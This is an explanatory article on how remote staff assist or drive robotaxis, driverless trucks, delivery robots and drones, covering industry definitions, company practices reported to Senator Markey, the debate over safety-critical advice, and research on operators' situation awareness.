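# Remote assistance and remote driving of driverless vehicles, delivery robots and drones

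## Why driverless machines still call on people

In remote operation, a person in another location helps a machine with its movement. Companies that run driverless taxis, trucks, delivery robots, farm machines and drones employ people to do this because these machines occasionally encounter situations their software cannot handle, with nobody on board to help. The work can be either remote assistance or remote driving. In remote assistance, the person provides information, advice or approval while the machine's own system continues driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates over a wireless link.

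Much of the public evidence comes from robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers. Waymo, the largest American operator, had 4,488 vehicles at the end of November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In China, Pony AI reported 2,768 robotaxis in its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its rival WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site. These three fleets, which exclude Baidu's large Apollo Go service, together exceed the roughly 8,000 commercial robotaxis that the International Energy Agency counted worldwide after 2025, a figure cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026).

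### The driving system and its limits

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver, such as the cameras, sensors and computers that take a robotaxi from a station to a hotel with the front seats empty. Cruise control is not an ADS, because a person still steers and watches the road. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) follows standard J3016 from the engineering body SAE International, which ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and uses the term ADS only for Level 3 and above.

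The system's job is the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road. On a trip to the supermarket, this includes spotting a child near the kerb, slowing down, signalling and turning into the car park, but not choosing which supermarket to visit.

Today's driverless systems can operate only in some places and conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed a system. A robotaxi built for dry city streets leaves its ODD when snow begins to settle. It can also leave its ODD on an ordinary street, such as when a road crew has dug up a junction overnight.

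When the system cannot continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as being parked at the kerb. A driver does the same by pulling onto the hard shoulder when steam comes from under the bonnet. The risk is minimal only in a relative sense, because a car stopped in a live lane can be hit by other traffic or hold up an ambulance, and with nobody on board it may stay there until someone helps.

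Most of the demand for remote staff comes from the limits of driverless systems. According to Shi and colleagues, researchers and practitioners agree that current systems cannot realistically handle every traffic situation that a driver in the vehicle manages today. When an obstacle stops a vehicle, a company without a remote operator can wait for it to clear or send someone out in a van. Remote staff can also save money. A driver can account for more than half the cost of a conventional taxi, Salvador notes, while one remote worker can support several vehicles. The saving therefore depends heavily on how rarely the vehicles need help.

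### What the remote operator has to settle

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists give a truck the kind of context that a dispatcher gives a human driver, for example about an unusual road closure. The other replies and Waymo's earlier descriptions of its service show what else remote staff do.

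Some requests are about what an object is. Shi and colleagues give the example of a shadow or road marking that the software has mistaken for an obstacle, where the vehicle only needs to be told that it can drive over it. Others are for permission. May Mobility's letter describes agents who approve manoeuvres that the vehicle has proposed but that fall outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. A third kind is about how to get past a blockage. Motional, another robotaxi developer, mentions a temporarily blocked pick-up area, where the agent may suggest two lane changes in a row to reach the outer lane rather than waiting for the traffic to clear.

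Sometimes a person has to move the vehicle. Tesla's letter lists a low-speed "nudge" forwards or backwards among its remote commands and, as a last resort, direct control by the remote operator at no more than 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a field representative. Much of the work is more routine. Waymo's agents, for example, also check whether a cabin is empty or clean.

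Other machines need similar help. A delivery robot may need a person to judge whether it is safe to cross a road. A driverless tractor may stop in front of a shape in the crop that turns out to be a clump of weeds, and a drone's pilot may have to choose another place to land.

The reasons vehicles need remote help change as the software improves. Motional reported that getting past unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by early 2026, a drop it attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. These figures don't measure how often a Motional car needed help in either year. Waymo wrote that its requests per mile had fallen "materially" but gave no number. All seven companies declined to tell Senator Markey's office how often their remote staff step in.

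### One episode, stage by stage

Suppose a robotaxi is driving along a narrow two-way street where a road crew has set out cones in an odd pattern. The cones may close the car's lane, or only the parking bays beside it.

1. The software cannot settle what the cones mean. What can go wrong here is misplaced confidence, since a system that takes a closed lane for an open one has no reason to send a request. One of the faults behind Waymo's November 2026 recall, Rivers reported, was that its robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes. A remote assistant cannot correct an error of that kind if no request goes out.

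2. The car slows or stops. Motional describes a controlled stop, and its interactions typically take place with the vehicle stationary or moving very slowly. The danger is a stop in the wrong place. Waymo has built a tool for one such case, a car that has come to rest in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road: a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026 Waymo had used the tool only in training.

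3. The car sends a request. In Motional's system the request carries a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The connection may be weak or absent at that moment, so the car needs something safe to do in the meantime. Aurora sets the requirement that a truck's safety should not suffer if nobody responds, for whatever reason; the truck would then carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

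4. Dispatching software assigns a person. Waymo matches the request with a free agent who holds the right certification. At Tesla, operators watch a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car at will. The obvious failure is a shortage of people, most likely when one cause stops many cars together, as a power cut that darkens a city's traffic lights might.

5. The person looks at the scene and gets their bearings. Waymo's *Fleet response*, a description of the job from 2024, lists live pictures from the car's outside cameras, a three-dimensional drawing of what the car's sensors have detected, and a way to rewind the pictures. From these the agent has to build situation awareness, a grasp of what is around the vehicle and what will happen next, and may build it wrongly. The drawing is an uncertain guide in just these cases, because it comes from the perception software that may have misread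 the scene in the first place.

6. The person answers, or drives. For the cones, a Waymo agent might confirm which lane they close, tell the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path for it. The answer can be mistaken. It can also be right when the agent gives it and wrong a few seconds later, if a worker picks up a cone or a van pulls out.

7. The car's system checks the input. May Mobility's system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and Waymo's letter refers to a video in which the car held off from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The check is weaker than it sounds in one situation. If the assistant marks an area as drivable where the system had detected an object, Shi and colleagues warn, the system may ignore that object, and its ability to avoid a collision may suffer. Senator Markey's office also holds that a federal accident investigation involving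 a Waymo car casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their systems ignore dangerous advice.

8. The car resumes its trip. It may get past the cones and stop again twenty metres on, or the street may prove impassable. Motional and Waymo then send a crew to deal with the car in person.

9. The person leaves. A Waymo agent returns to a common pool and takes the next request, from whichever vehicle sends it. Leaving too early is the risk. For Shi and colleagues the assistant may stop watching while the vehicle stays within its ODD, but must keep watching if the advice has taken it outside.

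Waymo told Senator Markey, who was preparing legislation, that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests on their own before an agent answers, and that the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds". While a car waits, its software keeps working on the problem, and the truck or pedestrian that caused it often moves. Waymo gave no counts to support its statements, but they are plausible, because a system that sends requests early, even when it could proceed, will inevitably send some it doesn't need.

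The stages carry different kinds of risk. If the request fails to get through, nobody is free, or the agent takes a long time to understand the situation, the car usually sits still and the trip is delayed, which annoys the passenger and is sometimes a hazard to other people. An undetected error at the start, a bad suggestion that passes the check, or an operator who leaves too early can result in a car moving where it should not be.

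### The remote operator and the driver in the seat

Some automated cars keep a person in the driving seat. At Level 3, the system drives in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the person may do something else but must take over on request. Like a remote operator, this person joins the task late, after doing something unrelated, but is already in the car.

A driver in the seat knows more about the situation than a remote operator does. Even after reading for twenty minutes, the driver knows roughly where the car is, what the weather is like and whether the road has been busy. They feel the car brake or lean, hear sirens, and can turn to look behind. The remote operator may have seen none of the trip. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that agents do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a set of vehicles, and for that reason rejects a comparison with aircraft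 dispatchers, who follow a flight from beginning to end. An agent's previous request may have come from a different car in another city. The agent feels no motion and sees the road on a screen as it was a fraction of a second ago.

A remote operator usually has time to assess the situation. A driver who gets a takeover request at speed must find the hazard and act on it within seconds, while taking on the whole dynamic driving task at once. A remote assistant normally helps a vehicle that has already stopped or nearly stopped, and whose own system is still responsible for braking and avoiding collisions. If the assistant spends ten more seconds looking at traffic cones, the passenger waits ten seconds longer.

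That advantage depends on the machine having stopped somewhere safe. Waymo's cars send some requests when they could carry on, so an agent may be looking at a car that is still moving. Aurora's trucks use freeways, where pulling over takes room and a truck stopped in the wrong place is a serious hazard. A fixed-wing drone has to keep flying forwards to stay up, so it cannot stop in the air and wait for an answer.

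## Advising a vehicle and driving it

Six of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey wrote that their remote staff do not drive the vehicles. The seventh, Tesla, wrote that its staff may do so in rare cases. Answering a question is clearly remote assistance and turning a steering wheel is clearly remote driving, but drawing a path on a screen or telling a stopped car to creep forwards is harder to classify.

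### The standard definitions

SAE J3016 defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of information or advice, by a person elsewhere, to a driverless vehicle operated by its automated driving system (ADS). It is meant to let a trip continue "when the ADS encounters a situation it cannot manage" (J3016, quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). Remote driving is the "real-time performance of part or all" of the dynamic driving task by a remote driver. It also covers the fallback, which is the response when a system fails or leaves its operational design domain. SAE's examples of remote driving are braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear.

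Remote driving is a broad category because SAE's definition includes performing only part of the driving task, so someone who only brakes a vehicle from a distance while its software steers is a remote driver. Remote assistance is narrower because an event must prompt it, so a person who only watches a fleet on screens is not assisting any vehicle. Waymo's practice goes slightly beyond SAE's wording, since its cars also request assistance when the software could confidently continue without it.

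BSI (2023), the British standards organisation, widened the definition of remote assistance to include advice to passengers and other road users, and expressly excluded driving, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention. United Nations experts drafting rules for automated driving could not agree on what "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to define both terms as support with tactical decisions, such as whether to change lane, while the system still performs the whole driving task. Shi and colleagues note that some researchers use "remote intervention" differently, for actions such as ordering a vehicle to make a safe stop or switching off its driving system.

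### Where the vehicle uses the input

Shi and colleagues propose a test based on which stage of the vehicle's software uses the operator's input, regardless of the operator's equipment.

At the "sense" stage, the software works out where the vehicle is, identifies the objects around it and predicts where they will move. At the "plan" stage, it picks a behaviour such as waiting or overtaking, finds a collision-free path and sets the speed along it. At the "act" stage, a controller sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes to keep the vehicle to the plan. If the software uses a person's input only for sensing or planning, the person is giving remote assistance. If the input goes directly to the controller or to the steering, throttle and brakes, the person is performing the dynamic driving task and is a remote driver.

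When a robotaxi stops at an odd arrangement of cones, a remote agent might report that the left lane is closed, which helps with sensing by correcting the car's model of the road. The agent might instead tell the car to use the right lane, which helps with planning. The agent is not driving in either case, because the car's software still has to work out the movement and carry it out.

Shi and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show that the type of controls doesn't determine whether a person is assisting or driving. A vehicle has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, and a remote assistant with a steering wheel and pedals responds as a driver would. If the assistant steers around the shadow, the software treats it as an obstacle. If the assistant steers straight ahead, the software treats the road as clear. The software uses the steering only as a yes-or-no answer, and the assistant's wheel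 never turns the vehicle's wheels. Conversely, a person who clicks arrows with a mouse is driving if each click goes to the vehicle's controller.

*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) lists four forms of remote assistance: changing what the vehicle perceives, planning a path together with it, placing waypoints, and guiding its trajectory. A trajectory is a path with speeds attached, so a person who supplies one has done most of the planning. By the test of Shi and colleagues, this is still assistance as long as the vehicle's own system can verify the input, override it or replan.

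Hans and Walter also describe "shared control", in which a remote driver steers and brakes but the vehicle overrides commands that would cause a collision. The person is still driving, as they would be in an ordinary car with automatic emergency braking, so a safety check by the vehicle does not by itself turn driving into assistance.

Engineers who know the software can apply the test precisely, but it is difficult for anyone else to apply. A regulator could watch an operator for a whole shift without knowing whether the operator was advising the vehicle or driving it. The regulator would need to know where each input goes after it reaches the vehicle, and companies treat much of that design as confidential.

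### From a yes or no to a steering wheel

The inputs can be ranked roughly by how many decisions they leave to the vehicle, from nearly all to almost none. The table places the companies in this ranking based on their letters to Senator Markey and, for lane closures, Waymo's 2024 description of its service.

| Input | Example | Stage that uses it | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a question | The dark patch is a shadow | Sense | Waymo, Zoox |
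| Lane closure | The cones close the left lane | Sense | Waymo, Aurora |
| Approved manoeuvre | The vehicle may carry out the lane change it has proposed | Plan | May Mobility, Motional |
| Drawn or suggested path | Go round the van on this line | Plan | Waymo, Zoox, Motional, Tesla |
| Low-speed nudge | Creep forwards a short distance | Plan or act, depending on the software | Tesla; Waymo in training only |
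| Direct steering | Turn left and accelerate | Act | Tesla, as a last resort |

Aurora describes the narrowest role. Its specialists supply context, and Aurora says it built the truck so that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate it remotely. May Mobility's agents likewise have no access to the electronic controls for speed, braking or steering. Nuro, which tests driverless cars in three American states, says only that its assistants give "limited, structured input". This makes them advisers, but the description is too general to show how narrow their role is.

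At an emergency scene or in unusual road conditions, a Motional agent may also direct the vehicle to move or to stop safely while the agent assesses the situation. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, calls its assistants "tacticians". They can see what the vehicle detects and its planned next move, and may suggest a path. Zoox says this team also monitors its fleet, which Waymo says its own agents do not do. Zoox's tacticians step in only on request.

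There is much less evidence about the Chinese operators. In the transport newsletter piece *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) reports that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide have remote operators who can drive the vehicles. Waymo's letter also refers to Chinese and American companies that use "teleoperations", though Waymo competes with them. If these accounts are right, Apollo Go and WeRide belong with Tesla at the top of the ladder. Neither account explains how often staff drive the vehicles, at what speed, or what other steps come first, so their rules can't be compared with Tesla's.

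Hans and Walter give two reasons why most of the American companies advise their vehicles remotely rather than drive them. First, assistance fits easily into an existing driving system, because the person's answer replaces one piece of perception and the rest of the software works as before. Second, most robotaxi developers build their own remote systems, and assistance demands less of the hardware and software than driving does. Companies such as Vay in Berlin have instead made remote driving their whole product.

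Hans and Walter think that developers choose assistance too readily. Their example is a driverless truck travelling mainly on highways between two depots. If the lane markings disappear for several miles, a remote driver can take over while the truck is moving and cover the whole stretch. An assistant has to wait until the truck has stopped, can resolve only a local problem, and may have to help again further on. Hans works for Vay, so he has an interest in this conclusion, and the comparison rests on argument rather than on trials with trucks. It also assumes that a vehicle must stop before it gets help, whereas some of Waymo's requests come from cars that could keep driving. Still, the argument seems sound for long stretches that the software can't handle.

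### How a Waymo request works

A Waymo car's software starts every request for help, usually resolves the question itself before an agent answers, and can follow, delay or reject any advice. Waymo says it tests the software's ability to reject unsafe paths with every new release. An agent's account gives access only to the tools that agent has qualified to use.

One episode can involve more than one answer from the agent. In Waymo's video of the car that waited for a cyclist, the car reverses to make space once the road clears. The agent then proposes that it merge back into the road, and the car does so. The agent influences most of what the car does here without steering it.

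Waymo gives its most difficult work to an Event Response Team of its most senior agents, all of whom work in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, collect data for reports to regulators and arrange towing. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road from between stopped cars near a school, causing minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, according to a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US federal accident investigator, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

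The same team has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road. The car travels a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. The tool has so far been used only in training. Waymo also wrote that its staff cannot start driving a car remotely.

Whether the tool fits that statement depends on details Waymo did not give. The agent decides that the car should move, but the speed and available steering angles are preset. If the car's software can refuse the prompt and otherwise plans the move itself, the agent is assisting. If the prompt goes directly to the controller, the agent is performing part of the driving task, even below walking pace. The risk is probably small either way. A car that stays stopped beside fast traffic is in more danger than one that moves a few metres at 2 mph, provided the agent has checked that the shoulder is clear.

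### How Tesla staff come to drive

Tesla's remote operators begin with much the same work. Tesla wrote that they help only when the driving system or a passenger requests it. They can talk to the passenger, advise the vehicle, change its path, or give it a new destination or waypoint. They can also restart a system, lock or unlock the doors, and nudge the car.

Direct control comes last, once the operator has exhausted every other available action. Several conditions then apply:

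- The operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less.
- Tesla's driving system must grant access.
- The quality of the connection and the condition of the car's systems must pass a check before the car accepts any command.
- The car's software limits acceleration and enforces a maximum speed of 10 mph.

For the first condition, Tesla gives the 2 mph threshold in its reply about remote driving, but writes in its reply about cybersecurity that direct input can begin only when the car is stationary. Either rule prevents an operator from taking control of a car at speed, which makes the system useless for an emergency in moving traffic. That is consistent with its stated purpose of recovering a car that is stuck in a bad place.

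Waymo's car creeps to the shoulder at 2 mph, while Tesla allows a person to take over only at 2 mph or below and then drive at up to 10 mph. At 10 mph the car covers about four and a half metres each second, so a moment's inattention matters. Tesla's direct control is clearly remote driving under SAE's definition, however brief or rare it is. The nudge is harder to classify. It is assistance if the operator asks for a metre of forward movement and the car plans it, but driving if the operator's command moves the car.

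Tesla also says its operators are "responsible for ensuring safe trip progression" when the vehicle requests help, whereas the other companies place responsibility for safe movement on the vehicle's own system.

### The industry's best practice and Waymo's audit

The companies that only advise have a common reference, the best practice on remote assistance that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023) published in November 2023. AVSC is an industry programme attached to SAE, and Aurora says it led the work on the definitions. The document describes a process in which the vehicle collects data, a "trigger" leads to a request, and the assistant responds. Triggers are circumstances that exceed what engineers designed the system to handle.

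AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes an example of remote assistance. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and a crew has sprayed temporary lines that lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle is not normally allowed to drive. The vehicle sends its sensor data to a remote assistant, who looks at the scene and confirms that it may follow the lines. The vehicle then drives itself around the blockage.

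The best practice separates remote assistance from remote driving, dispatching, monitoring and customer support, even where one person does several of these jobs. It also treats assistance as "non-safety critical". An assistant's job is to keep the trip going, and the vehicle must stay safe without relying on them to notice a danger and prevent an accident.

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme against the AVSC document. The auditors examined training and daily practice and spent several days at a remote assistance site. According to Waymo's letter, they also reviewed cybersecurity and considered whether the agents' activities met the definition of assistance rather than driving. They found that Waymo's policies and practices followed the document.

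The audit is useful evidence that Waymo's agents do the kind of work the company describes, but weaker evidence that their advice is safe. Waymo's announcement does not report how often agents gave wrong answers or how often the car rejected their advice. An audit against the best practice also relies on that document's premise that assistance is not safety-critical, which is the part critics dispute. Neither Waymo's announcement nor its letter mentions whether the auditors considered the 2 mph tool.

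AVSC (2026) published a second best-practice document in August. It covers the training, qualification and assessment of remote assistants and the human factors that affect their performance.

### When advice decides what the car does

Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but during a power cut they may also request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) described the effects of a large power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. From about 5 pm, requests far exceeded their usual number and agents took longer to respond. Some cars stood at dark intersections until someone confirmed that they could go, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

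Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, where 829 of its cars had operated at some point. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The total includes stops for ordinary traffic and other causes, so it does not show how many cars were waiting for advice. Still, the episode suggests that cars sometimes depend on advice to proceed. They controlled their own steering and brakes throughout, but some did not move because they were waiting for confirmation. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which should reduce such requests.

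A late answer leaves the car stopped, but a wrong one may send it into danger. Wrong answers are the main concern of Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years. AutoVision News quoted him calling the AVSC document "useful and timely". He added that frequent requests were a matter of cost rather than safety, and that the danger was a confused vehicle failing to send one.

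Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, is much more critical. He lists what assistants might have to decide: what a police officer's gesture means, whether a shape is a person or a trick of the light, when to enter the opposite lane to pass an obstruction, or whether a car can safely move after it may have hit someone. He considers these driving decisions with lives at stake, and thinks it matters less whether the remote person has a steering wheel than whether their decision can harm someone. He cites a January 2024 case in which a Waymo car drove through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell, apparently while reacting to the car, though no injuries were reported.

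The companies reply that the vehicle checks every suggestion. Zoox makes the strongest version of this claim. It writes that the robotaxi will not follow guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk, even if the tactician is looking at an outdated picture.

This is convincing for dangers that the vehicle can detect. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car's sensors can still pick up the cyclist. It is much less convincing for whatever the vehicle was unsure about when it requested help. A car asks about the colour of a traffic light because its software cannot determine the colour with enough confidence, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. It can still brake for a moped that it sees crossing in front, but by then it has entered the intersection. The same weakness applies to the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?",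 which *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) gives in its account of a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus in Austin.

Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, calls the letters to Senator Edward J. Markey "really problematic" because they imply that remote staff have no responsibility for safety. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the senator's office, goes further and cites the companies' use of remote staff as a reason to question how autonomous their vehicles are.

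Koopman is right that advice can be safety-critical, as the January 2024 case shows. But his test would make a poor definition of driving. A dispatcher who sends a car into a flooded street can also cause harm, as can an engineer who marks a closed road as open on a map, and neither is driving. Who controls the vehicle from moment to moment still matters, because that determines who or what has to brake when a child runs out. Shi and colleagues' test identifies who or what has that control, but it does not measure how much depends on the remote agent's answer. A company can pass it while its agents make decisions that could hurt someone.

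### Advice outside the design domain

Shi and colleagues themselves qualify the claim that the vehicle stays in charge. They require the assistant to keep watching once advice has taken the vehicle outside its operational design domain, because the vehicle's system can no longer reliably avoid collisions there.

Waymo describes no such exception. It says that its system is in control at all times and that its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. Both positions can be correct if the agents' advice always keeps the cars within their design domain, or if agents stay with a car that leaves it. Waymo's letter does not address this case, and the company withheld its system's specific boundaries as confidential.

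There are signs that this case occurs in practice. Waymo has published an example in which a car meets a truck on a narrow, blocked street. The car does not normally use private driveways, but an agent guides it into one to make room for the truck to pass. A driveway may still be within the limits that Waymo's engineers set, since a car may be able to handle a place it usually avoids. In the AVSC example, too, the vehicle drives onto a shoulder where it is not normally allowed. The best practice as a whole concerns situations that exceed the system's design capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the assistant's role as non-safety-critical.

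Waymo could reasonably answer that understanding a situation and avoiding a collision are separate abilities. A car that cannot tell which lane the cones have closed may still be able to detect a road worker and brake. If so, it can accept advice about the lane and remain as safe as before. This defence works for advice that permits the vehicle to go somewhere, but not for advice that an object isn't really there, because the software may then ignore something its collision avoidance would have reacted to.

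Under Motional's rule, a vehicle will not proceed if its system detects an object in the planned path, whatever the remote agent suggests. Taken literally, this means an agent could never tell the vehicle to ignore a shadow that the software has mistaken for an obstacle, so Motional would have to find another path or send someone to the car. A company that lets its agents overrule such detections will recover more vehicles remotely, but it depends on each agent being right.

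The problem gets worse if the connection fails halfway. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated vehicle that reaches a construction site outside its design domain and proceeds with a remote operator's help. The link deteriorates in the middle of the site. The operator can no longer control the vehicle properly, and the automated system cannot be relied on to stop it safely because it was not designed for these conditions. The vehicle might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

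As Brettin and colleagues read it, SAE's J3016 standard does not directly address remote assistance or remote driving outside the system's design domain. For a lost connection, it refers to "failure mitigation", such as stopping in the lane, which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition.

Brettin and colleagues propose permitting remote operation only where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, using a separate system built for that purpose. A company would then have to show that its vehicle could stop safely in the middle of the construction site without help before an operator could guide it in. Waymo and Motional say that their vehicles can find a safe place to stop if they lose the connection. Neither says whether this still holds after a person has advised the vehicle to go somewhere it would not have gone alone.

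## Understanding a scene one was not watching

Remote operators often start "with zero prior awareness of the situation", as Mutzenich writes in the doctoral thesis *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Royal Holloway, University of London, 2022). They then have to work out what is happening from video while the vehicle waits or, in some cases, keeps moving.

### Perceiving, understanding and foreseeing

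The most cited definition of situation awareness comes from the American engineer Mica Endsley, whose early research was with military pilots. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) quotes her definition as perceiving the elements of an environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehending their meaning and projecting their status into the near future. Endsley treats these as three levels, each of which depends on the one below.

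*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), applies the levels to a remote operator. At level 1 the operator perceives the road layout, signs and other road users. At level 2 they work out what matters for their purpose. For example, a pedestrian crossing the vehicle's lane matters because the operator wants the vehicle to continue along it. At level 3 they predict how the situation will unfold.

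Suppose a robotaxi has stopped at a junction where the traffic lights are out. The operator has to notice the unlit lights, a van on the left, a cyclist half hidden behind it and two people on the kerb. Several camera views appear at once, so the operator must also work out which way the car is facing and which view shows which side. If the link carries no sound, the operator will not hear the van's engine.

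To understand the scene, the operator must realise that the van is waiting its turn, not parked, and that the people on the kerb are looking at its driver because they want to cross. The operator also needs to know why the robotaxi stopped, which may not be because of the most striking thing in the picture. To predict what happens next, they must judge who will move first and whether the car can clear the junction before the cyclist emerges. A still picture is not enough, because speed shows only as change over time. An operator who has not noticed the cyclist cannot predict where the cyclist will go.

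The levels overlap in practice. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich and colleagues (2021) showed eight road videos to ten ordinary British drivers recruited online. When each video stopped, the participants described aloud what was happening and what would happen next. Their answers mixed the levels. For example, all of them mentioned a parcel van in one video, and its markings supported the prediction that it would keep stopping to make deliveries. The researchers concluded that people combine understanding and prediction rather than finishing one before starting the other.

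Participants also described things that were not in the video. One reported a second roundabout, and another reported a car that had flashed its lights. A third claimed to have indicated before passing a vehicle, which the video could not have shown. The researchers attribute this last error to expectation, since drivers know that they should indicate. An operator who has seen hundreds of road closures will probably recognise the next one quickly, but may fill in its details from memory in the same way.

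### How researchers measure awareness

The standard method for measuring situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). A researcher stops a simulation, blanks the screens and asks the participant what was there and what was about to happen. The score depends on how well the answers match the simulation.

Mutzenich adapted the method to videos of real roads, with one question for each level. "What colour were the traffic lights?" tests perception, "Why are you waiting behind the blue car?" tests understanding, and "What direction will you go in the next few seconds?" tests prediction. Ninety-four ordinary drivers watched 16 videos and answered about half the questions correctly. The researchers had replaced many questions that were too easy after a pilot study, so the score partly reflects how hard they made the test and does not show that a remote operator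 would miss half of what is on a street.

Critics object that SAGAT relies heavily on memory and samples awareness only when the simulation stops. It also misses anything the researcher did not ask about, such as a driver's awareness of the weather. Still, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites a solid body of research in which people with higher SAGAT scores also performed their tasks better.

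Some researchers ask questions while the task continues instead of freezing it. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness* measures how long pilots controlling several drones take to look towards the right place when asked where an aircraft is. Eye tracking doesn't require questions, but a person can look at a cyclist without noticing the cyclist.

Asking people whether they have understood the scene is much less reliable. Lu and colleagues had participants rate how difficult the task was and whether they had enough time. Neither rating correlated significantly with how well they did. This matters for remote operation because operators normally decide for themselves when they have seen enough.

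### How many seconds people need

Lu and colleagues measured how awareness builds up with viewing time. Their 34 participants, aged 20 to 31, had driving licences but were not trained operators. Each watched 24 animated clips from the viewpoint of a car travelling at 28 metres per second (63 mph) in the middle lane of a three-lane highway, with four or six other cars around it. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster, or travelling at the same speed.

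Longer clips led to better reconstructions, but some parts of the scene took much longer than others. A vehicle at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres every second, so it travels 134 metres in the ten seconds an operator might spend getting oriented. The table lists the experimental results with the distance a vehicle would travel in the same time.

| Viewing time | Result in Lu and colleagues' experiment | Distance at 30 mph | Distance at 63 mph |
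|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | No measurable improvement after this in placing cars in the right lane | 40 m | 84 m |
| 7 seconds | No measurable improvement after this in the number of cars | 94 m | 196 m |
| 12 seconds | No measurable improvement after this in the cars' positions | 161 m | 336 m |
| 20 seconds | Judgements of relative speed still improving | 268 m | 560 m |

The eye-tracking data may explain why participants took longest to judge speed. Between the second and fourth seconds, they looked about equally at the road ahead and the mirrors. Later they looked mostly at the road. They seem to have found the cars first and then followed individual ones.

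The 20-second figure should not be applied directly to a city junction. The other cars in the clips differed from the viewer's speed by at most 2.5 metres per second, and some by only half that. At the smaller difference, a car shifts less than nine metres relative to the viewer in seven seconds, which is hard to see. Crossing traffic moves much faster relative to a stopped robotaxi, so an operator might judge it sooner. But a junction also has pedestrians, signals and crossing paths, and the participants did not have to deal with any of these or make any decisions.

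Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over!*, estimated that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. Going by the 2017 results, that is long enough to know roughly what is around the car but too short to judge well which vehicles are closing in.

Experiments on drivers who take back control of an automated car suggest a similar range. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel and colleagues, 2016), drivers in a simulator resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. They needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when they had been driving all along. In another simulator experiment, 50 people played a computer game on a tablet while the car drove itself. Those with four seconds' notice looked at an average of 29% of the hidden hazards,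 compared with 47% for those with six seconds' notice.

Drivers can take the controls well before they understand the scene. In an earlier simulator study that Lu and colleagues describe, drivers had their hands on the wheel after about 1.5 seconds on average but took about three seconds to check a mirror. Sester, Vollrath and Cheng (2021), in *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication*, also note that drivers need more time after taking control to perceive everything relevant. A remote operator's quick response is therefore weak evidence that they have understood the scene.

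### A stopped vehicle, a moving vehicle and a single question

An operator who takes over a stopped vehicle at first knows nothing about the scene, but can usually spend 20 seconds looking around. The scene may change in that time, so the operator needs to look again just before setting off.

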